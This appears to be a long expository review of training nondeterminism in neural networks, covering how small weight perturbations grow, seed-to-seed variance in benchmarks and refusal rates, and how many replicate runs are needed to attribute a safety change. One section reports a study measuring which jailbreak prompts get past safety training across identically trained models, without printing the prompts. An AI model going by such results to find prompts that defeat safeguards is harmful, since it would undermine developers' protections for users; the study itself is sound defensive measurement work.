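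In gradient descent, the simplest form of training, each step moves a weight by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. If two copies of a model differ by a small amount δ in that weight, after one step they differ by about (1 − ηh)δ, where h is the curvature of the loss, or how fast the slope changes as the weight moves. The difference shrinks when h is positive but below 2/η, as in a gentle valley, and grows when h is negative, as on a ridge. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times larger. The difference also grows when h is above 2/η, as in a very steep valley, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and these curvatures change during training, so the formula explains why differences can grow but doesn't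 predict by how much.

### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this growth in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, the random cropping and flipping of images, or the varying arithmetic of the GPU library. They trained 100 networks for each source. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points for each source, and 0.26 when they varied everything. Two networks typically disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images.

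They then fixed every source of variation and changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Over 100 such networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points and the disagreement was 10.6%. In one pair, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the two accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

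The effects of the different sources of randomness are therefore not additive. Any source that changes the weights at all starts the same growth in differences, and this growth accounts for most of the final variation. If a developer removes rounding noise but lets the data order vary, the finished models will be hardly any more similar. The size of an edit is also a poor predictor of the size of its effects.

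The result held for ImageNet, a larger image dataset, and for a small language model of an older design, where one-bit changes produced disagreement on 17.7% of predictions, against 17.4% for all sources together. The effect was weaker on handwritten digit recognition, an easy task, where one-bit changes produced 0.30% disagreement, against 0.56% for all sources together. Flipping a bit changed none of the test predictions of linear models, which have no hidden layers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) replicated the main finding but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

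### The Butterfly Effect experiments

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when during training a network is this sensitive. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly perturbed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end on the same batches, with the same random numbers and deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two copies finished identical, so any difference at the end came from the perturbation.

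They used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights in the direction of an update computed from one random batch, much like an extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random noise in all directions, in proportion to the scale of each layer's initial weights. The researchers set the size of both relative to the network's initial weights, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 1% of their size. They compared the finished networks in four ways:

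- **L² distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- **A loss barrier** shows whether the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. The researchers blended the weights in varying proportions, such as 30% of one network and 70% of the other, and computed the loss of each blend. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the same blend of the two networks' own losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the halfway blend has 1.13, the barrier is at least 1. A barrier near zero means that the networks probably share a valley, or basin.
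- **The barrier after permutation alignment** allows for networks that are the same apart from the order of their neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Permutation alignment reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. If the barrier then disappears, the networks differed mainly in their ordering.
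- **Angular CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares the internal activity of the two networks on the same inputs. It is an angle, with 0 for matching patterns and π/2 for unrelated ones.

The main experiments used a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, batch perturbations of 0.01% produced large barriers. Perturbing a single weight at that scale was enough, even though the change is well below the noise from ordinary GPU arithmetic. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied at about step 125, only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% still produced a barrier.

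The early gain in stability can't be due to a falling learning rate, because the rate was still rising at step 125. It rose gradually over the first 2% of steps, a period called warm-up. A warm-up ten times longer made training more stable, as did a wider network with fewer layers, and the two together helped more than either alone. None of these settings removed the barriers from perturbations at the very start. The paper's main text describes larger batches as stabilising and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) as destabilising, but its appendix reports the opposite for both.

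Permutation alignment didn't reduce the barriers, and networks with higher barriers also differed more in their internal activity. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the perturbed networks had probably learned different functions, though they concede that a better alignment method might find a match.

### How long the sensitive period lasts

Other experiments on image classifiers also find an early sensitive period. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) reports that copies of a network trained from a shared checkpoint with different random noise reached the same loss basin if they separated after an early point in training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, perturbed two networks by about one part in ten million while keeping all other noise identical. Perturbations before a certain point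 led to loss barriers and frequent disagreement on test images, and later ones had far less impact. That point came at about step 2,500 for one network and between steps 100 and 500 for the other.

An experiment by Summers and Dinneen fits this picture less well. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let random factors vary. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when those factors varied from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually as they moved the separation later. The choice of measure probably explains more of this result than the type of noise does. Two networks in the same basin have no barrier between them but can still classify individual images differently, so their accuracies can differ by chance. The noise may also have contributed because it continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed each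 network once, but the 2020 experiments also used continuing noise and still showed early stability. A safety case depends on measured properties such as refusal rates, so the result on accuracy is more relevant to it.

Researchers also disagree about how the difference grows. In a chaotic physical system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially at first, and the formula (1 − ηh)δ would give the same pattern if the curvature stayed constant. Kwok and colleagues found that neither L² distance nor barriers grew exponentially over training. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) found that the growth pattern depends on the learning rate. The researchers trained a network with only 83 parameters to classify iris flowers by species, using plain gradient descent with no randomness after initialization.

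At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance between neighbouring copies drifted slowly upward, sometimes falling, with no exponential phase. The pattern was similar for initial perturbations of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁴. At a learning rate of 1, most starting points showed an exponential phase with a rate of about 0.33 per step. At that rate, a difference doubles about every two steps and would grow a hundred-millionfold in 56 steps. The study's evidence against exponential growth is therefore limited to low learning rates and very small networks. If growth followed a fixed exponential law, a developer could calculate how late an edit must come to be harmless, but otherwise the developer has to measure it.

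### A flipped bit and a changed filter

Suppose the developer has a deterministic pipeline and trains three models with the same seed. Run A uses the old recipe, and its model refuses 98% of the harmful requests. Run B differs from Run A only in the last bit of one initial weight, and its model refuses 96.5%. Run C uses the new data filter, and its model refuses 95%.

Every run repeats exactly, so the developer knows that the flipped bit caused the 1.5-point gap between A and B. Without the flip, the model would have refused 98%. In the same sense, the filter caused the three-point gap between A and C. Both causal claims are true of these models, but the developer can't infer from them what would happen with another seed, where the same flip might raise refusals.

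Telling the two cases apart requires averaging over many seeds, because in a single comparison the weights of B and C could easily end up equally far from A's, and some bit flips might lower refusals by three points. Flipping the last bit of a random starting weight leaves the recipe practically unchanged, so the gaps between A and B should average out to about zero. The gaps between A and C should average out to the recipe-level effect of the filter. If that effect were a loss of half a point, 2.5 of the three points between this A and C would be luck.

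Luck contributes ε(new) − ε(old) to the gap between A and C. Sharing the seed helps if these two terms are positively correlated. When training has amplified an early difference, the terms may be nearly independent, and comparing A with C is then no more informative than comparing two runs with different seeds. Determinism can't separate the effect of the missing pages from the effect of the disturbed updates, because it reproduces both.

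Run B is still useful as a control. If its meaningless change moves refusals by 1.5 points, the developer has reason to doubt that the filter caused all of a three-point gap. A single control run gives only a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, but the developer would learn less by repeating run A.

### When a shared seed or checkpoint helps

Sharing a checkpoint is most useful when the change comes late in training. If the developer alters only the reward signal, both versions can start reinforcement learning from the same pretrained checkpoint, which also saves compute. Random variation in pretraining then can't explain a difference between them. However, the new reward might have a different effect on another model pretrained with the same recipe. If the change is a pretraining filter that applies from the first batch, there is no trained checkpoint to share.

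Short fine-tuning at a low learning rate takes fewer and smaller steps, so a difference has less opportunity to grow. In every setting that Kwok and colleagues tried, perturbations later in fine-tuning led to smaller barriers. Fine-tuning was especially stable in a 50-layer image classifier trained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned on another. Starting from well-trained checkpoints, they found barriers close to zero for perturbations of up to 1%.

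The results for language models were less reassuring. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, on several text-classification tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable on two of them. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, for 5,000 steps on school mathematics problems, and more pretraining again led to higher barriers. They suggest that a heavily pretrained model may have fitted its original data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this explanation. The developer therefore can't assume that a heavily pretrained model will be stable in fine-tuning. It is safer to repeat the control by perturbing the shared checkpoint slightly, running the unchanged fine-tuning recipe, and measuring how much refusals change.

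Reinforcement learning probably needs this check more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The fine-tuning experiments used fixed examples, so the two copies always trained on the same text, but in reinforcement learning the copies can soon be training on different answers.

### Different weights, similar behaviour

A large distance between two sets of weights doesn't imply a large difference in behaviour. In the stable image classifier, a perturbation of 0.001% near the start of fine-tuning left the two copies an L² distance of 39.4 apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases. A barrier measures how badly blends of two models perform, not how differently the two models behave, so two models with a high barrier between them might still refuse the same share of requests.

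The weights of language models also diverge widely. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a full pretraining rerun of a one-billion-weight model with the same seed but without deterministic settings. The final weights of the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.110, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two models with different seeds had a similarity of 0.0004. In this single rerun, ordinary variation in the arithmetic separated the weights almost as much as a new seed did.

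Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that perturbing a language model's checkpoint at step 2,000 by one part in 100,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA after further training, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Because PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, has two options per question, 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none. A score of 56% is only a little above chance, so the model may have scored the two options almost equally on many questions, and a more capable model might change fewer answers. The sensitivity was concentrated in short periods of training, which recurred across seeds and model sizes but were not visible in the loss curve.

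A larger experiment with image classifiers showed the same thing. Jordan trained 60,000 networks from one recipe, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, yet only 36% of them classified one particular photograph correctly. Similarly, two of the developer's models could both refuse 98% of the requests but fail on different ones. A stable average is therefore not enough for a safety case that depends on the model refusing one especially dangerous request.

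Evidence on large language models is thin. Most of the detailed perturbation experiments used small image classifiers, which see the same pictures many times, whereas a language model may see most of its pretraining text only once, so a sensitive period of 0.5% of training may not carry over. Kwok and colleagues describe the training dynamics of billion-weight language models as "severely understudied", and they averaged their own fine-tuning results over only two runs. Larger models may behave more alike across runs, even if their weights are no more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next token. The models first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never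 did.

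## How much models trained from one recipe differ

The usual size of ε, the luck of one run, determines whether a three-point gap between two refusal rates is large. Researchers normally express that size as the standard deviation across replicate runs. If ε is roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the average. Published standard deviations range from 0.1 to more than 10 percentage points, depending on what the researchers measured and which stage of training they repeated.

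### Average scores after pretraining

Ten models of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 design appear to be the largest language models with published replicate pretraining runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained them for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), using the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the initial weights. The table gives their results on six of the paper's 13 benchmarks. The last column gives the sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions, which estimates how much one model's score would change with a fresh set of similar questions.

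| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across ten runs (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
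| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

The runs differed by less than the sampling error on every test, because all ten models answered the same questions and got many of the same ones right or wrong. The two smallest tests gave the largest spreads. A one-point gap between two replicate runs would be very unusual on HellaSwag, but a two-point gap on COPA is only two questions.

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the spread further. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models of 3 billion weights with different initial weights and data orders averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 for three repeats of the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-weight run, each on different data. Their scores on one science test varied more,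 from 73.8 to 75.1. These three models shared the first 90% of their training, so full runs probably vary more.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less reassuring results, with accuracy varying greatly on the benchmarks across eight 1.3-billion-weight models trained with different seeds. Fixing the data order and varying only the initial weights still left substantial variation. HellaSwag was again among the more stable measures, so a developer can't take the spread on one test as a guide to another.

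### Runs that go wrong

A standard deviation describes the usual variation between runs well but can miss an occasional bad run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed for each run set both the initial weights and how documents were grouped into batches. Most of the 50 runs developed similarly. Their accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and the information about grammar and meaning in their internal activity changed in similar ways at every size.

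Two of the ten runs at the largest size were exceptions. Their loss spiked during training, their accuracy fell suddenly, and they were the only runs to finish more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of four tasks. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states, using summary measures of the weights such as their size and variance. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs began to deviate from that order long before their scores got worse, entering one state too early and later going back to others. This didn't give a usable early warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final accuracy reliably.

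If two runs in ten go wrong, a developer who trains three replicates has about an even chance of seeing no bad runs. Engineers would notice a loss spike and probably restart from an earlier checkpoint, so this kind of failure should be rarer among released models. A bad run that doesn't show up in the loss would be more dangerous for a safety case.

Fine-tuning can fail in a similar way. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs near 84% and two near 47%, roughly the level of guessing, would give almost exactly these figures. Some of the runs probably failed to learn the task, in which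 case none of the five models had an accuracy close to the average.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found two-peaked distributions across seeds in several language tasks. They argue that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow because the share of successful seeds rises gradually. When a property has two peaks, the chance that a run lands in the worse group is more useful to a developer than the average and standard deviation.

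### The same score with different answers

To measure how much models with similar scores differ in their answers, van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5% of them. In *PolyPythias*, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The larger models became more accurate during the later steps, but their kappa did not rise.

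Fehlauer and colleagues used five of these ten seeds for the comparison described in the previous section. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree completely. The timing of the four phases they found suggests what drives each one:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token.
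2. From step 16 to 256, they learn how common each token is. Since this is the same for all of them, they quickly become alike.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they start using context and diverge sharply. Their loss keeps falling, so each is improving in its own way.
4. After step 2,000, the slow reconvergence begins, at about the time when the models get better at using distant context.

The models converged well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finished training further apart than they had started. This pattern may matter for refusals, because the names of dangerous materials and procedures are mostly rare nouns, but Fehlauer and colleagues didn't study refusals.

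Zhou, Savova and Wang draw the same distinction for fine-tuning, between macro effects on average scores and micro effects on individual answers. They define consistency as the share of test items on which two models agree, averaged over the ten possible pairs of seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied little between seeds, averaging 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. But consistency was 94.8%, so two models with different seeds gave different answers to about one question in 20.

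Their most striking example, from a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), is unreliable. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% but say that pairs of models were both correct on only 52.3% of items. If two models are each right on 90.3% of items, both must be right on at least 80.6%, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong. The BoolQ figures are consistent with one another.

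### Jordan's objection

Jordan argues that much of the variation in average scores depends on the particular images in the test and is almost no guide to which models are better. A run that produced a better image classifier should score higher on any set of similar images. To check this, he split the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into two halves and compared his 60,000 networks on both. After long training, the best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second.

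His explanation is that the networks make nearly independent errors. Let qᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If a mistake on one image doesn't make a run more or less likely to misclassify another, the standard deviation of the test score across runs is

(1/n) √(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)).

For Jordan's longest training, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, he estimated that the standard deviation between networks would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

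Jordan also shows why a finite test makes some variation unavoidable. His networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that among the images that 30% of runs label as a cat, about 30% really are cats. The runs therefore disagree on images that are hard to classify, and a finite test contains only a limited sample of these, so the runs' scores differ. For a task with two possible answers, he derives a variance between runs of about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. An error rate of 10% on 1,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, even when no run is better than another.

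Testing language models adds noise unrelated to training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports testing nine finished models, using 20 random seeds to generate each model's answers. Scores on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, and suspect that small or badly written tests are a better explanation than real differences in bias.

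Jordan's argument would help the developer whose new model refuses 95% of harmful requests instead of 98%. If errors are independent, the spread across runs can't exceed the sampling error, so the gap between two replicate runs would have a standard deviation of at most the 0.8 points calculated in the first section. Chance would then be a poor explanation for the three-point drop, and the developer should look for another cause.

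Jordan also found exceptions. When he trained for four passes through the data instead of 64, the measured spread was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if errors were independent, and he attributes most of the spread to real differences in quality. A language model that sees most of its pretraining text only once may resemble these short runs more than the long ones. Fine-tuning could also be unstable. He fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each and estimated that real quality had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger.

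Unfamiliar inputs are the exception most relevant to safety testing. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. He didn't know why the sketches produced more variation. Prompts written to get past a model's safeguards are often deliberately unlike ordinary requests, so they may resemble the sketches more than the photographs. Another reason for caution is that in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated fine-tuning with different seeds produced roughly twice as much variation as the sampling error usually reported, which is more than independent errors allow.

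### Refusals and harmful answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, directly measured how the seed affects harmfulness. They fine-tuned models of 1 and 7 billion weights from Meta and Mistral on two datasets, each with 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers and no questions about safety. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

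In the most extreme case, the 1-billion-weight model scored as low as 0.73 or as high as 0.82 after four passes over the same data, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Fraser and colleagues mention this case when discussing answers generated at temperature 0.7, where random word choice adds to the variation from training. Each score also has a sampling error of about two points. Sampling error alone would not usually produce a nine-point range over five seeds in one setting, but such a range is less surprising when it is the largest of 20 settings (two models, two datasets and five checkpoints). The typical effect of a seed is therefore smaller than nine points.

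Fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in every combination, so the main result was clear despite the variation across seeds. That variation obscured smaller effects. Raising the temperature made the 1-billion-parameter model more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed could have concluded the opposite.

Some safety properties vary more across seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to refuse. At matching stages of training, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points. The rate of wrongful refusals differed by up to 8 points on one test of harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. By contrast, *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden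 States* (2026) found a standard deviation of only 0.003 over three fine-tuning seeds for a measure of social bias computed from a model's internal activity.

Evidence on reinforcement learning is scarcer. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports training runs with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measures how far a model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its direction changed with the seed. Each result was statistically significant when the researchers tested that model alone, but their test accounted only for the noise in measuring one model, not for the variation between runs.

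### Which harmful requests get through

The most detailed evidence on safety comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The researchers started from 75 public models of 1 billion weights, which other developers had pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds for each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

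This gives each model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates. The researchers compared the lists by correlation, which is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. A rate estimated from twenty answers is imprecise, so even two tests of the same model would have a correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two lists' reliabilities, estimated by comparing odd-numbered answers with even-numbered ones. For example, if both reliabilities were 0.95, a raw correlation of 0.76 would become 0.80.

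The table compares three kinds of model pairs. The second measure counts a prompt as a reliable failure if a model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The third measure is the second model's failure rate divided by the first model's, on the 10% of prompts where the first model fails most often.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable failures that carry over | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth |
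|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.994 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.931 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.919 |

Repeating pretraining lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order on all 25 datasets. The prompt wording that worked best on one model remained the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

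All the models nevertheless share most of their weaknesses. Even models trained on different data had a correlation of 0.779, and a new run failed only 7% less often on the worst tenth of prompts. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and to fail on the strongest prompts. When the researchers removed the general effects of wording and subject from 1,212 of the prompts, the difference between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A new run mainly changes how a model responds to particular combinations of wording and subject.

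Reusing the pretraining seed made little difference. The reruns from the previous section, whose weights diverged widely, had a correlation of 0.844 in these tests, counting the original run. That is much closer to the correlation for separate seeds than for a shared run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect. Such differences may not show up in ordinary measures such as validation loss. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), reruns of small models with the same nominal seed finished within 0.0029 of the original validation loss.

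The overall rate of failure depended more on the data. The researchers attribute 49% of the variation in this rate between models to the pretraining dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety examples. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the dataset's share. A single model's failure rate typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its dataset. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so chance affected a model's failure rate about as much as the choice of dataset did.

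The judge model often missed refusals, which limits how far these numbers can be trusted. When the researchers corrected for its errors, the average non-refusal rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8%. They also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Models from the same run again agreed more than models from separate runs, so the judge's errors don't explain the pattern. However, the 3.44-point figure is based on the judge's inflated rates and on models that often failed to refuse. A model that refuses 98% of requests has less room to vary, so the developer can't apply the figure to it directly.

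### Whether the objection covers safety tests

These results allow a rough test of Jordan's objection. With 3,212 prompts and an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.88 points, but the measured value is 3.44, about four times as large. A model that failed more often than the rest on some prompts must therefore have tended to fail more often on other prompts too. Jordan did not find this pattern in his well-trained image classifiers.

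Many of the prompts reuse the same wordings and requests, so they are not 3,212 independent trials. This overlap alone could explain the figure if the prompts formed about 210 independent groups and every prompt in a group succeeded or failed together. That assumption is extreme, since models from separate runs agreed on most prompts. It seems more likely that the runs differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks generally, at least on prompts of these kinds.

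A test of ordinary size can't measure how much runs differ in rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, nine out of ten tests with 1,000 requests will show no failures. A model from another run might do it ten times as often and still show no failures in more than a third of such tests. Jordan's calculation removes the noise of a finite test from the measured spread between runs, but here the spread would be almost entirely noise, and the remainder would be too small to estimate.

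The objection also concerns only averages, so it doesn't help a developer who needs one particular request refused. Models that match well on today's tests may also diverge later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models that refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning diverged during identical later training, although they differed in their final pretraining data as well as by chance.

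### Frontier models

Researchers don't seem to have published replicate runs of any frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), though a company may have described some outside the research literature. Cost is an obvious reason. Even for the much smaller models in *Pythia* (2023), the developers decided against replicate runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

The trend with size is unclear. Average benchmark scores stayed stable at 7 billion weights, and larger models in Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments became more alike late in training. But the only bad runs in *PolyPythias* occurred at its largest size. On one dataset in the jailbreak study, repeating pretraining lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The drop was slightly smaller at 1 billion, but three sizes are too few to tell whether it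 would keep shrinking up to the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

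## Measuring the effect of a change: how many runs it takes

A developer whose refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 95% can ask whether these two models differ, or whether the new data filter lowers refusals in general. In the notation of the first section, the realised difference is

D = p(new) − p(old) = Δ + ε(new) − ε(old),

where Δ = μ(new recipe) − μ(old recipe) is the recipe-level effect. Testing the two models on more requests gives a better estimate of D. To separate Δ from the two ε terms, the developer has to train more models.

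How far D typically lands from Δ depends on its variance:

Var(D) = σ²(new) + σ²(old) − 2 Cov(ε(new), ε(old)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score across replicate runs of a recipe, and the covariance measures how much the two runs' scores vary together by chance. If both recipes have the same σ and their chance variation is independent, the variance of D is 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. When the change has no effect, chance produces a gap larger than 1.96 × √2 σ ≈ 2.77σ in one pair of runs in 20. This is the usual threshold for attributing a difference between two single runs to something other than chance.

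The examples below assume that σ is 2 percentage points, which is within the published range but isn't a measurement of any real model's refusals. They also use the normal distribution, which is only approximate for a rate close to 100%. Under these assumptions, two runs must differ by about 5.5 points to exceed what chance would usually produce. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the developer's three points in about 29% of pairs of runs. The sampling error of that gap was only about 0.8 points, so the two models almost certainly do differ on requests of this kind, but the developer still knows very little about the filter's effect.

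Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, apply the 2.77σ threshold to speech recognition, where researchers usually train each system once. They fine-tuned one model with six seeds and measured its word error rate for each ethnic group of speakers. The ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest had a standard deviation of 0.278 across seeds. Two systems trained once each would therefore have to differ by 0.77 in this ratio to reach the threshold.

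### Pairing runs by seed

If the luck of the two runs has correlation ρ, the variance of D becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). The threshold in the example falls from 5.5 points to 3.9 with ρ = 0.5 and to 1.8 with ρ = 0.9. With ρ = 0, sharing a seed doesn't lower the threshold. For the reasons given earlier, ρ is likely to be higher when both runs start from a late checkpoint than when their recipes differ from the first batch onward.

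*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) provides a small check on ρ. It compared two methods of training image classifiers, using the same two seeds for each method, and correlated the scores that different models gave to individual images. Across methods, the correlation was 0.878 for models with the same seed and 0.876 for models with different seeds, so sharing a seed added almost nothing. Both values are high, probably because the same images are hard for all the models. This is only a hint about ρ, since it comes from four runs and concerns individual images rather than overall scores.

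Pairing also leaves less information for estimating the spread, because the analyst works with the n differences within pairs instead of 2n separate scores. With five runs of each recipe, a paired gap must exceed 2.78 estimated standard errors to count as significant, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired one. If chance affects the two runs in a pair independently, pairing makes an effect slightly harder to detect.

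### More questions or more runs

A model's score depends on both its training and the choice of test questions. If each run takes a freshly drawn test, Knopov and Shvai show that the two sources add:

Var(score) = σ²(training) + v.

Here v is the square of the sampling error defined in the previous section. A longer test reduces v but leaves σ²(training) unchanged. Averaging over more runs reduces both.

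Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. One accent had only 51 recordings in the original test, while each accent had about 1,500 in the larger one. The interval for sampling error shrank to a ninth of its width, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

An error bar that accounts only for the choice of questions can be far too narrow. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, a supposed 95% interval of this kind contained the true difference between two training methods only about 53% of the time when the seed had a large effect. Training more models didn't help, because the interval still left out the differences between them.

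Developers usually give every model the same questions. The spread of the scores then includes all the variation between runs on that test, so adding v would count variation that doesn't occur. Knopov and Shvai illustrate this with 25 replicate runs of BERT on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Adding v would have raised the number of runs needed for one comparison from 5 to 20.

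With a shared test, however, the result applies only to the requests in that test. Suppose the new filter damages refusals mainly on subjects that the developer's 1,000 requests barely cover. Training 100 more models and giving them the same test would make the estimate for those requests more precise, but it would still miss most of the damage. If the requests are a random sample from a wider population, the developer can estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of requests by resampling them, or reduce it by drawing more. If that population is a poor match for real misuse, the developer needs a different test to detect the problem.

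### How many runs detect an effect

Suppose the developer trains n models with each recipe and compares the averages. If the runs are independent, the luck remaining in the difference has a standard deviation of

SE = σ √(2/n).

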